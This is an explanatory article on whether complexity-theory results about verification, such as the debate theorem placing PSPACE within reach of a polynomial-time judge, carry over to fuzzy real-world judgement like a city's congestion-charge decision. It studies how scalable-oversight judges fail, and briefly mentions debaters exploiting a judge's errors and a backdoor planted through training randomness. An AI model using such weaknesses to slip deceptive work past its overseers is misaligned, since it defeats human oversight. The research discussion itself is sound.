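# Do complexity-theory results about verification apply to real-world judgement tasks?

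## What complexity classes measure and what judgement tasks are

Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time, memory or other resources a computer needs to solve them. Some of its central theorems show that a checker with little computing power can sometimes confirm an answer it could not have found. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have drawn on these theorems because people will need some way to tell good work from bad if AI systems come to know more than the people in charge of them. Methods meant to let weaker supervisors evaluate the work of more capable AI systems are called scalable oversight. One of the best known is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a weaker judge picks the winner. Its inventors used complexity theory to argue that it could work.

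Researchers disagree about whether complexity-theory results about verification apply to real-world judgement tasks. The theorems concern exactly defined problems and describe the hardest inputs as input size grows without limit. But people would most want help with questions such as whether a policy is wise or a piece of research is good. Each of these questions is a single case, and experts often disagree even about what would count as a right answer.

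### Decision problems

The basic object of complexity theory is the decision problem, a yes-or-no question asked of every input string, with the correct answer for each fixed in advance. For example, "Is this number prime?" is a decision problem whose inputs are the whole numbers, written in digits. Each number has a right answer whether or not anyone has worked it out. "Is 91 prime?" is only one instance of that problem, and a program could get it right just by printing "no". Complexity theorists want a single method that answers every instance correctly.

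Questions that need more than a yes-or-no answer usually have a related decision problem. In *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible*, Fortnow (2022) imagines a Facebook employee who has to find 300 users who are all friends with one another. In the decision version, known as Clique, the input is a network and a number k, and the question is whether the network contains k members who are all linked to each other.

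Input size, usually written n, is the length of the input string. A complexity class is a set of problems grouped by how the resources needed to solve or check them grow with n. A class contains whole problems, with all their instances of all sizes, so a single instance doesn't belong to a class.

### P, NP and PSPACE

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if there is some fixed number k such that it finishes within roughly nᵏ steps on every input of length n. P is the class of decision problems that have a polynomial-time algorithm. Deciding whether a list is in alphabetical order is in P, since a program can compare each entry with the next and finish in one pass. Exponential running times grow much faster. At n = 100, a method that takes n² steps needs ten thousand, while a method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, and that number doubles with each symbol added to the input.

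NP is the class of decision problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. The usual example is Sudoku, where the question is whether a partly filled grid has a valid completion. Finding a completion can take a long search, but checking one is quick, because it only requires comparing the grid with the puzzle's printed digits and confirming that each row, column and box contains every digit once. For the Facebook question, Fortnow counts 44,850 pairs of users to check, which is tedious for a person but trivial for a computer.

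A problem is in NP if it has a polynomial-time checker with two properties. When the right answer for an input is "yes", the checker accepts some string, called a certificate, whose length is at most polynomial in the length of the input. When the right answer is "no", the checker rejects every certificate. The rejection condition attracts people who think about supervision because it holds however clever or dishonest the source of the certificate may be. But membership in NP guarantees short proofs only for "yes" answers, so a completed grid proves that a Sudoku is solvable, while an unsolvable Sudoku may have no short proof that a solution does not exist.

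Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker that can solve the problem itself does not need a certificate. The P versus NP question is whether the reverse holds, so that every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. It was still open on 3 December 2026, when Lance Fortnow predicted in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that he would see no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". By contrast, *AI's assault on the impossible* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) quotes fellow theorist Scott Aaronson's feeling that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far", alongside rumours that AI companies are holding back results.

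A proof settling whether P equals NP might matter less in practice than the question's fame suggests. Fortnow points out in the same post that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, and that even if P ≠ NP, programs could still work well on the problems people care about.

PSPACE is the class of decision problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in n, with no limit on time. The standard examples are two-player games. In the board game Hex, the players take turns filling one cell each, so a game on an n-by-n board ends after at most n² moves. The decision problem is whether the player to move can force a win from a given position. The answer is "yes" if that player has a first move after which, for every reply, they have a second move after which, for every reply, they have a third, and so on until they win. Showing one winning sequence of moves proves little,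 because a complete strategy has to cover every way the opponent might play. On an 11-by-11 board, there are more than 10²⁰⁰ orders in which the players could fill the 121 cells.

A program can still explore these lines of play one at a time, storing only the current line and which alternatives it has tried. This uses little space but can take a very long time. The same method shows that PSPACE contains all of NP, since a program can check every possible certificate, erasing each before it tries the next. A game also resembles an argument between opponents, and the main theorem about debate states that, in an idealised model, a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE by judging a debate.

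### Worst case and asymptotic

Complexity classes are normally defined by the worst case, which is the input of a given size on which a method does worst. A problem belongs to P only if some algorithm stays within the time limit on every input. For NP, the checker must also reject every certificate, however misleading, when the correct answer is no. For PSPACE, the memory limit must hold even for the most complicated board position.

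A proof that a problem lies in P is a strong guarantee because it covers every input, including one chosen by an adversary. A proof that a problem is hard is a weaker result, because it shows that any fast algorithm fails on some inputs but leaves open how often anyone would encounter them. Clique is NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. The decision version of the travelling salesman problem, the problem of finding the shortest route through a list of places, is also NP-complete. Students once learned to give up when they met an NP-complete problem. Fortnow now teaches NP-completeness as a starting point for other approaches because, as he writes in Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), good tools can often solve or approximate the instances that come up in practice. His 2022 article describes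 how Bill Cook and colleagues found a walking tour of 49,687 British pubs and proved that no shorter one exists. Theorists use a separate set of definitions, called average-case complexity, to measure performance over a stated probability distribution on inputs.

The definitions are also asymptotic, meaning that they describe behaviour as input size grows without limit and ignore constant factors. An algorithm that takes n² steps and one that takes a billion times n² steps count as equally fast. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is still fast enough to place a problem in P, though it would be useless on an input of ten symbols. NP likewise allows any polynomial bound on the checker's running time and the certificate's length, and PSPACE allows any polynomial bound on memory.

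No finite set of inputs affects which class a problem is in. There are finitely many 9-by-9 Sudoku puzzles, so a program with an enormous table of answers could in principle look up any of them in a fixed time. Ordinary Sudoku is therefore formally an easy problem, which is why Fortnow calls the puzzle NP-complete only "on an arbitrarily sized board". Chess on its usual 64 squares is formally easy for the same reason.

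In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which showed very clearly how far an asymptotic result can be from anything a computer will ever do. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula made of three-part clauses. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2 to the power cn steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is some constant above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as 2 raised to a power proportional to n·log log n/√(log n), apart from a polynomial factor. That exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, so the hypothesis is false.

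Szeider calculated, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), that the version of the algorithm that attains the announced bound simply tries every assignment on any formula with fewer than 2 to the power 131,071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a formula of that size. Although the refutation removed the assumption behind many conditional hardness results, Fortnow expects, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the solvers engineers already use.

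### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Alignment researchers also classify tasks by how well people can tell whether they were done properly. Leike distinguished crisp tasks from fuzzy ones in "Crisp and fuzzy tasks", a November 2024 post on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) treats the distinction as a spectrum. In that paper, a crisp task has clear evaluation criteria on which experts reliably agree, such as proving a mathematical result or writing code for an experiment. A fuzzy task, such as drawing out the implications of a research paper, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good.

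A crisp task has what computer scientists call a specification, a statement of what counts as a correct answer that is precise enough for people to settle disputes about correctness. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing test problems for AI systems, offers a way to tell whether a task has one. Suppose two experts read the task description and each writes a program to check answers. If the task is well specified, any answer that passes one program should pass the other. The guide recommends discarding tasks such as "make this game more fun", where grading is subjective.

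A task is crisp when there is an agreed standard for what counts as a right answer. Decision problems are as crisp as tasks can be, because their definitions specify the right answers, but those answers can still be hard to check. For example, whether a player can force a win from some position on a huge Hex board is a precise question, yet a person who is told "yes" may have no practical way to confirm it. Complexity classes group problems by the computing resources needed to apply the standard.

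A task can be fuzzy because its goal is unclear, or because success is hard to check even when the goal is clear. *Benchmarking Real Work*, a two-part series on measuring AI capability, makes this distinction and argues that fuzzy tasks seldom make it into benchmarks because they are hard to grade. Test scores therefore come disproportionately from crisp tasks, which limits them as evidence about judgement.

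People can do some fuzzy tasks reliably. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding whether an image contains a bus. Hardly anyone could write down rules that separate buses from all other things, but here human judgement can replace the missing specification, and a theorist might reasonably model the person as an oracle, a black box that answers any query in one step.

Hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks are the ones on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. Extra reviewers catch many independent mistakes, but when reviewers share a blind spot, adding more of them mostly adds confidence. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light. Physicists abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. They could correct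 the error because they could test their hypotheses and try again. Bowkis and colleagues think this kind of correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify with confidence.

They worry about AI systems that do alignment research, which will have to judge, for instance, what a model's results on an honesty test imply about how it will behave after release. If developers train these systems on the approval of human reviewers, the errors that survive will tend to be ones reviewers do not notice.

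### A city considers a congestion charge

An ordinary judgement task is far from a decision problem. For example, a hypothetical city council asks an AI system whether to adopt a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre at busy hours. The system answers "yes" and gives forty pages of argument. None of the councillors is a transport economist, and they have to decide whether to believe the answer.

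The council's question has a yes-or-no answer, as a decision problem does, but it has no fixed input. The input to the question about primes is a row of digits, and nothing else is relevant. The council's input might include traffic counts, bus timetables, air-quality readings, the city's debts and what the mayor promised at the last election. Nobody has specified which material counts, and one more survey could reasonably change the answer. The council could fix the input by asking only what a particular file of evidence supports, but that better-defined question would differ from the one it has to vote on.

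The question also has no family of sizes, because one city is deciding once and nothing in the case corresponds to the input size n. A theorist could invent a sequence of cities with ten districts, a hundred, a thousand and so on, and ask how the work of checking grows with the number of districts. But the councillors have forty pages to read, and they could not work out from the growth rate alone whether they can check them.

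A claim about averages, such as that the system gives sound advice on 95 per cent of questions like this one, requires a distribution of instances. That could cover every city that has ever considered a charge, cities of similar size with similar public transport, or all the questions this council might put to the system over the next ten years. The success rate could differ widely between these populations, and the council's question doesn't specify which to use.

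The decision also has no agreed answer, partly because the councillors have different goals. One wants emptier roads, another wants revenue for buses, and a third mainly wants to protect people who drive because no bus reaches them. They could all accept the same forecast and still vote differently. If they agreed on a single aim, such as a 15 per cent cut in traffic within two years, the standard would be much clearer. But the evidence would arrive long after the vote, and only for the option the city chose. If the city introduced the charge, nobody could observe its traffic over the same two years without it.

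Some questions in the forty pages have clear right answers. A clerk can check whether the revenue table adds up, or whether a study cited on page 12 contains the figure the system took from it. Predictions of how drivers will adapt to the charge may well be hard to supervise in the full sense. If people tend to dread a charge beforehand and accept it later, judges who assess the forecast before the vote will share that bias, and so will a larger panel.

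## The argument from complexity classes to human judgement

The councillors could ask a second AI system to attack the forty pages, let the first one reply, and continue the exchange until they could tell which system was right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems with a game like this. Two systems, usually called Alice and Bob, see the same question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and then a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

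*AI Safety via Debate* gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could feel sure after any of these statements and still be wrong, so the debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind. By then the judge has heard only a few of the relevant considerations, but they are the ones each debater thought most damaging to the other's case.

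To see how much debate could help a judge, Irving and colleagues modelled the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm and gave the debaters unlimited computing power. A judge working alone can handle problems in P. If one system supplies an answer with supporting evidence, the judge can handle NP, because the evidence serves as a certificate. If a second system can reply, the judge can handle questions of the form "Can Alice make a statement that survives every possible reply from Bob?", and each further turn adds another layer to the question. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can handle PSPACE.

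The theorem is that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge that reaches the right answer on every input after a debate of polynomially many turns, if both debaters play optimally. Optimal play means that neither debater ever misses a winning move.

### A debate with three moves

The proof treats a logical formula as a game. An example is the formula "There is an x such that, for every y, there is a z such that (x or y) is true and y differs from z," where each variable is either true or false. Logicians write the opening as ∃x ∀y ∃z. In the game, Alice picks x, then Bob picks y, then Alice picks z. Alice wins if both conditions hold. The formula is true exactly when she can force a win.

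| x | y | z | x or y | y differs from z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | yes | no | Bob |
| true | true | false | yes | yes | Alice |
| true | false | true | yes | yes | Alice |
| true | false | false | yes | no | Bob |
| false | true | true | yes | no | Bob |
| false | true | false | yes | yes | Alice |
| false | false | true | no | yes | Bob |
| false | false | false | no | no | Bob |

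Alice wins only three of the eight endings, but the sentence is true. She first sets x to true, which satisfies the first condition, and then gives z the opposite of the value Bob chose for y. If she had to choose z before Bob chose y, Bob could copy her choice, and the sentence would be false even though the table would be the same.

The judge needs only one row of the table. Suppose Alice plays true, Bob plays true and Alice plays false. The judge puts those values into the formula, finds that both conditions hold and declares the sentence true. One row would normally be poor evidence about the whole sentence, but it is good evidence here because Bob was trying to win and could have chosen a different value. If Alice had carelessly opened with x false, Bob would have played y false and won, and the judge would have declared a true sentence false despite reading the formula correctly.

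With a hundred variables, the table would have about 10³⁰ rows, and the judge would still check only one row. Deciding whether such sentences are true is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is in PSPACE and a polynomial-time program can translate any other PSPACE problem into it. The theorem follows directly.

Irving and colleagues also show how a debate can settle a count that would take the judge far too long. Suppose Alice says that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are really six. She has to split her count between the two halves of the range, and she claims four primes up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob challenges the second claim. Alice then claims two primes from 9 to 12 and one from 13 to 16, and Bob challenges the first of these claims. She now says that one of the two primes is 9 or 10 and the other is 11 or 12. Bob challenges the claim about 9 and 10, and Alice says that 9 is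 prime. The judge can check that 9 is divisible by 3, so Bob wins.

Each challenge halves the range, so a dispute over a false count of the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰ would narrow to a single number after about a hundred challenges. The same method works for a long computer calculation. Alice states what was in the computer's memory halfway through, Bob says which half contains the error, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about only one step. The judge may not have to read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that, for problems in PSPACE, a judge can decide the debate by inspecting a number of bits that grows only as fast as the logarithm of the input size.

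### Ranking alignment proposals by class

Other researchers asked which complexity classes other training methods could reach. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger (2020) assumed that a person can reliably solve every problem in P and nothing harder, that models have unlimited strength, and that the person can question the model during training. A proposal "accesses" a class if, for every problem in that class, the person has a strategy under which any optimal model gives the right answers. Hubinger soon moved several proposals to higher classes in a follow-up post, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020).

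The revised list includes three classes that each contain PSPACE. EXP is the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. NEXP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that a computer can check in exponential time. R is the class of decision problems that some program can solve, however long it takes.

| Class | Proposals |
|---|---|
| P | Imitation learning, in which a model copies a person's answers |
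| PSPACE | Debate |
| EXP | Amplification, in which a model copies a person who can put sub-questions to the model; a variant in which the person scores the model's answers; recursive reward modelling, in which people judge a model's work with help from models; market making, in which one model predicts the person's conclusion and another looks for arguments that would change the prediction |
| NEXP | Debate with cross-examination, in which a debater can ask its opponent a series of questions and the opponent must answer each without seeing its earlier answers |
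| R | Amplification and market making with pointers, which are short references to texts of any length |

The proof for amplification shows what the person does in these results. It represents a long computation as a grid, with a row for each moment and a column for each memory cell. The person is asked what a particular cell contains at a particular moment. To answer, they ask the model about a few cells one moment earlier, apply the computer's rule and report the result. The grid can have exponentially many rows, but a row's number is short enough to write down, so each question stays small. An optimal model gives answers that are consistent all the way back to the first row, whose contents the person already knows.

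The person in these proofs applies one rule and trusts the model for everything else. Hubinger says explicitly that accessing a class means only that the answers would be correct at the optimum, not that the person could verify them. Hubinger adds that debate drops back to NP if one counts only what a polynomial-time person could verify. A proposal's place in the table therefore depends heavily on how much the person can accept from a perfect model without verifying it. One reader commenting on the post found these proofs less persuasive than the original one for debate, because they simulate a computer step by step and the reader didn't expect the methods to work that way in practice. The original proof relies on narrowing down a disagreement, which is what debaters are supposed to do.

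Researchers still rank verification methods by complexity class. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, compare seven protocols in which a weak but trusted verifier questions stronger systems called provers. Their table lists a single message from one prover under NP, debate under PSPACE, and their own two-prover protocol under NEXP.

### The inference and its five premises

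People who work on scalable oversight want to use it on tasks much less well defined than counting primes. Bowkis and colleagues list it among the possible ways to get reliable work from AI systems on hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, by splitting them into parts that people can evaluate more easily. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, call it "tempting" to conclude from the debate theorem that a human judge could supervise models that solve PSPACE problems. Irving and colleagues offered the theorem as an analogy, but writing the analogy out as an argument makes its assumptions easier to see.

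The argument starts from the theorem that, for any PSPACE problem, debate with optimal play and a suitable polynomial-time judge gives the right answer to every instance. Reaching a conclusion about real questions requires five additional premises.

1. Real questions have correct answers in the way decision problems do.
2. A person can stand in for the polynomial-time judge.
3. What holds for worst-case inputs bears on the questions people actually ask.
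4. Trained systems play well enough for results about optimal play to apply.
5. Asymptotic results bear on questions of fixed size.

The conclusion is that people could get correct verdicts on questions far beyond what they could answer or check by themselves.

The theorem applies to a problem whose answers are already fixed, with a judge defined to match them. Even without fixed answers, any finite debate with a consistent judge has a winner under optimal play, so the council would always get a verdict. If premise 1 is false, though, the verdict would show only which side can win before this judge. A councillor who wants emptier roads and another who wants to protect drivers could each judge a perfectly played debate about the congestion charge and reach opposite verdicts, and nothing outside the two debates would make either verdict wrong. The premise is much more plausible for parts of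 the question, such as whether traffic would fall by 15 per cent within two years under a particular scheme. Someone defending the inference could restrict it to claims like that and leave the choice between goals to the council.

Premise 2 is needed because the theorem lets one choose a judge to suit the problem, whereas the councillors' abilities are fixed. The prime-counting debate is encouraging because most people can easily add a few numbers and test whether a small number is prime. Irving and colleagues take the theorem to indicate that, above some threshold of judging ability, the debaters' abilities become the main limit. They leave open whether people are above that threshold.

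If people are below that threshold, strong debaters can make matters worse, because the side with the weaker case will look for the judge's mistakes. In the three-variable game, suppose the judge misreads one of the eight endings (x true, y true, z false) and gives it to Bob. Bob could already beat the opening x false, and he can now beat x true by playing y true. If he plays well, he will always win, so this one error changes the verdict on the whole sentence from true to false.

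Lechner and colleagues found a related problem in training. In their model, debaters learn from the judge's verdicts over many rounds and don't know the judge's rule in advance. For any constant d above 1, there are cases in which the debaters can make as few as d mistakes in total if the judge is reliable. But if the judge can err in k rounds, every learning method makes at least some fixed multiple of d × k mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answer after each guess, k wrong labels add roughly k mistakes in the long run.

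Demski raises a different worry about the judge in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. When Alice says there are four primes up to 8 and Bob doesn't object, the judge accepts the number without checking it, which is reasonable only if at least one debater is honest. Demski finds this strange behavior for a person and imagines a judge who weighs each claim on its merits. Such a judge supports an argument for NP but not for PSPACE. Some later protocols, such as the one in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), treat the person as an oracle instead.

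Premise 3 depends both on debate giving the right verdict and on debate taking people beyond what they could do alone. The first carries over to real questions, since a debate that gives the right verdict on every input gives it on the inputs people care about. But the evidence for the second is how hard PSPACE problems are in the worst case. If that hardness doesn't carry over, the distance between P and PSPACE doesn't measure how much a debate would add to a councillor's own judgement. The typical question might be fairly easy, or it might be difficult for reasons that have little to do with computation.

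Lechner and colleagues think AI's advantage is probably of this second sort. They argue that an AI system, however capable, probably won't solve worst-case instances of NP-hard problems (those at least as hard as everything in NP). They suspect that systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do well because they have learned something about the instances that occur in nature. If so, treating the judge as someone who lacks only computing time leaves out much of the difference between the judge and the debaters. An AI system may know, for example, how drivers behaved in forty other cities, which the councillors can't work out by thinking for longer.

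Careless play by Alice was enough to produce a wrong verdict in the three-variable game, and the theorem doesn't limit how often this happens when debaters are good but not optimal. So if premise 4 is false, a judge who makes no mistakes can still reach the wrong verdict. Irving and colleagues hoped that near-optimal play would also be nearly honest, but they said this was far from a solid argument. They thought training could find strong play mainly because self-play, in which a system improves by competing against copies of itself, had already produced superhuman Go players.

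In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) objected that the 2018 model needs an honest debater able to simulate AI systems for exponentially many steps. They designed a protocol that requires less computation from the honest debater. Lechner and colleagues add that a winning strategy can exist without any training process finding it. They construct cases in which two opposed debaters can never learn the right answers, but two cooperating debaters learn them after a constant number of mistakes.

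A commenter on Hubinger's post made the objection more general, arguing that physical machines can't solve problems outside P, so nobody can build the optimal models in these proposals, which would have to solve such problems. The commenter concluded that the existing safety arguments, which are about optimal models, don't establish the safety of anything training will produce. This is a good objection to reading the theorem as a guarantee about all of PSPACE, but it is less convincing for the systems people will use, because a system that can't play every possible debate optimally might still play well enough on the questions a city council asks.

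As for premise 5, a polynomial limit allows a debate of n¹⁰ turns, which would be 10³⁰ turns for a question of a thousand characters. The halving debates are far shorter, and they are the best reason to think the theorem could matter at ordinary sizes. Without the premise, however, the council can't infer from a problem's membership in PSPACE whether anyone could follow the debate it needs. Another commenter on Hubinger's post observed that a person can solve any satisfiability problem with fewer than ten clauses, even though the general problem is NP-complete, but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, even though that problem is in P.

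### Checking an answer and finding one

Arguments for scalable oversight often start from the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give this as the motivation from complexity theory in slides on their 2023 paper, then motivate debate by noting that a person need verify only one path through a tree of arguments. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) cites the 2018 debate proposal for the same idea. But the debate theorem is about whether a protocol gives correct verdicts, which it can do whether or not the answers were hard to find.

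Hammond and Adam-Day set out the two conditions such a guarantee normally has to meet. Completeness means that when the right answer is "yes", the honest prover gets the verifier to accept with high probability. Soundness means that when the right answer is "no", the verifier rejects with high probability, whatever the prover does. Neither condition depends on how long the verifier would need to solve the problem alone. For example, a person who checks a completed Sudoku against the rules will reject every wrong grid, whether or not P equals NP.

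The guarantee for debate needs no conjecture about hardness either. But unlike the person checking the Sudoku, who can catch a liar alone, the judge of a debate relies on Bob to find the flaw in Alice's case, and if Bob misses it, a false claim can win.

The claim that checking is easier than finding rests on conjectures, above all P ≠ NP. Debate lets a polynomial-time judge decide problems outside P only if P ≠ PSPACE, which would follow from P ≠ NP. If P equalled PSPACE, the debate theorem would still be true, but the judge could in principle answer the same questions without debaters.

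Recent shifts in opinion about these conjectures do not affect whether the debate theorem is true. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reports lowering his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent after the refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis. His confidence rose to 96 per cent in November 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP.

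Leike argued in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluation is easier than generation across a wide range of activities, and gave the widespread belief that P ≠ NP as one reason. Most of his other reasons were everyday ones, such as that comparing smartphones is easier than building a better one. He also cited an experiment at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. Writing a paper takes perhaps a thousand hours and reviewing it about twelve, yet the committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77 per cent of the time.

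That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. If a conference accepts a quarter of its papers, two committees choosing at random would agree on about 62 per cent of them. Reviewers can also agree and be wrong, because they can share a blind spot. Leike acknowledges that the principle has exceptions too. It is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog, but very hard to tell whether a given string of data is an encrypted picture of a dog.

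Leike's most important caveat is that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary work. Someone who controls only the random numbers used in training a model can plant a hidden flaw in it, and a reviewer who doesn't know about this trick would approve the code. Conference reviews provide little evidence about such cases, because few authors are trying to sabotage their readers. A soundness guarantee covers deceptive work by definition, but only when the judge and the question meet the theorem's assumptions.

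## Questions with no agreed specification

Complexity theory can't show that real questions have correct answers the way decision problems do, because a theorist has to fix the answers before measuring a problem's difficulty. The basic question of the field, as Gasarch (2015) states it in *Classifying Problems into Complexity Classes*, asks for the fastest algorithm for determining whether an input x belongs to a given set A. For primality, A is the set of prime numbers. For the congestion charge, A would have to be something like the set of full descriptions of cities that ought to adopt one. Many sets of city descriptions exist as mathematical objects, some including this city and others not, and the council has no way of saying which one it is asking about.

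### Easy to check by definition

Problems in NP are easy to check by definition, because a problem is in NP only if it has a fast checker. We can't infer from this how many of the questions people care about are in NP. If P ≠ NP, some problems with fast checkers have no fast solver, but this too is a fact only about problems with fast checkers.

*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, uses this observation to argue against the usual case for scalable oversight. Wentworth thinks people who have spent a long time on P versus NP come to believe that checking is generally easier than finding because they have been working on problems in NP, where checking is easy. From those problems they can conclude only that checking is easier than finding when checking is easy, which Wentworth calls a "less impressive claim".

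Wentworth's counterexample is the halting problem. A program halts if it eventually stops instead of running for ever. Generating a program that halts is trivial, since it can just print "hello" and end. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts, so verifying that a given program halts is impossible in general.

Several commenters thought the comparison unfair, since the generator picks one easy program while the verifier must handle any program. One of them preferred the example of semiprimes, numbers that are the product of two primes. A computer can multiply two large primes almost instantly, but recognising the result as a semiprime seems to require factoring it. Another commenter thought Wentworth had misunderstood the word "verify". In complexity theory, the verifier receives a proof along with the answer, but the person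 who wrote the halting program supplied none. A semiprime is also easy to check if its two factors are supplied. A verifier who can insist on a proof can also reject any program whose proof is too hard to follow.

A more technical reply was based on the fact that P and NP are classes of decision problems whose definitions leave the form of the proof open. If an algorithm can find a proof for every instance of a problem that has one, a checker can ignore the proof it receives and run that algorithm itself. So if theorists may choose the best proof system for a problem, checking a proof is never harder than finding one.

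These replies are right about the theory. The halting example is consistent with what complexity theorists believe about NP, and it has a clear specification, since every program either halts or doesn't. But Wentworth's main point still holds. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not be evidence that policy advice is easier to check than to write, because the conjecture covers only questions that come with a checker.

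### A fair chance of catching errors

The commenter who argued longest with the post said that most people get their confidence in checking from experience, not complexity theory. The commenter's examples were that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and that people can tell a piece of software is useful without being able to write it. They thought the halting example showed only that borderline cases are hard to judge. Someone who asks for a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall and receives one of 6.0000001 inches would need very precise instruments to check it, and would have to settle exactly what "tall" means, but could ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, a customer who can't tell whether a program halts can return it and ask for one that obviously does.

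An opponent in the thread answered that sending work back helps much less against an adversary, who will look for flawed work that seems clearly fine. On this view, everyday checking seems easy because standards are low. Reviewers don't have to catch every error in a paper, and if missing one carried a death sentence, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. The commenter replied that nobody would then feel competent to write papers either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a "meaningful probability" of catching fraud.

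Whether a meaningful probability of catching an error is enough depends on how many errors it takes to do serious damage. Suppose an auditor has a one-in-ten chance of noticing any given padded invoice. If the chances are independent, the auditor has about an 88 per cent chance of noticing at least one of twenty padded invoices. But an auditor with the same one-in-ten chance of noticing a single fatal weakness in a bridge will miss it nine times out of ten. Repeated chances to catch a mistake also help in research. Bowkis and colleagues note that in most fields, later experiments or the behaviour of real systems expose mistakes that nobody caught at first, but they don't think alignment research can rely on this.

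The commenter's best example was computer security. Telling whether a large program has a security hole is extremely hard, but confirming a hole is usually easy once someone has pointed it out. In a debate, a second AI system, Bob, could point it out. As evidence, the commenter cited results from a contest in which programmers write innocent-looking code that does something malicious. Lay readers could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone had explained them. The opponent objected that people would mostly fail to notice cases where an explained flaw was still too hard to confirm, and cited the unreliability of juries as indirect evidence that such cases exist. The commenter suggested looking at fields where claims can be tested directly. If Alice says a program has a hole and nobody can follow her reasoning, she can prove it by breaking in.

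A third participant asked how this process was supposed to end. An AI system reports a problem, people fix it, and the system reports another, but people never learn that the program does exactly what they want. Complexity theory has a counterpart to this worry. One example would prove that a program has a hole, much as a short proof can confirm a "yes" answer in NP. The claim that a program has no holes covers every possible attack, so it may have no short proof. A debate can support that claim only indirectly, when a strong opponent fails to find a hole.

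All of this depends on people agreeing about what counts as a flaw. In security they largely do, because a successful break-in is hard to dispute, and so is a wrong sum in the council's forty-page report. But suppose Bob objects that the report gives too little weight to people who live beyond the last bus stop. Every councillor can understand the objection, but showing them the relevant paragraph won't make them agree that it is a flaw. One commenter made a similar point about juries, whose verdicts may be unreliable because courts explain the criteria badly or because jurors ignore them.

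### Choosing a fridge

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth traces most of their disagreements with Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, to how hard verification is. Wentworth's best guess is that Christiano considers it generally easy, so that people can delegate most things successfully, including alignment research. Wentworth considers it generally hard, and gives household goods as evidence. Wentworth thinks thorough research into a random object in the house would usually reveal faults that would have been worth paying to fix. For example, a badly placed screen gives its owner a sore neck, and the owner may take a long time to work out why. Since buyers don't notice such faults in the shop, manufacturers have little reason to correct them. Wentworth expects delegated alignment work to be bad in the same unnoticed ways.

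Two alignment researchers disagreed. Mark Xu rejected this as an account of Christiano's views. Rohin Shah objected that Wentworth was attacking the claim that verification is easy, while the claim people defend is that verification is easier than generation. A hidden fault in a fridge counts against that second claim only if building a better fridge would be easier than noticing the fault. Shah's distinction is fair, but the second claim does little to help a council that can neither do the work nor check it.

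When a reader asked whether Wentworth expected AI systems to solve problems outside NP, Wentworth replied that most real-world problems are outside NP, and gave the example of finding the fridge that is best by the buyer's own long-term values. To place this problem in NP, Wentworth would have to write down a logical test that only the best fridge could pass. A perfect simulation of the buyer wouldn't help, because neither what people say they value nor what they choose is the same as what they value in the long run. A mathematical proof that a certain fridge was best wouldn't help either, because Wentworth couldn't tell whether its assumptions about those values were true.

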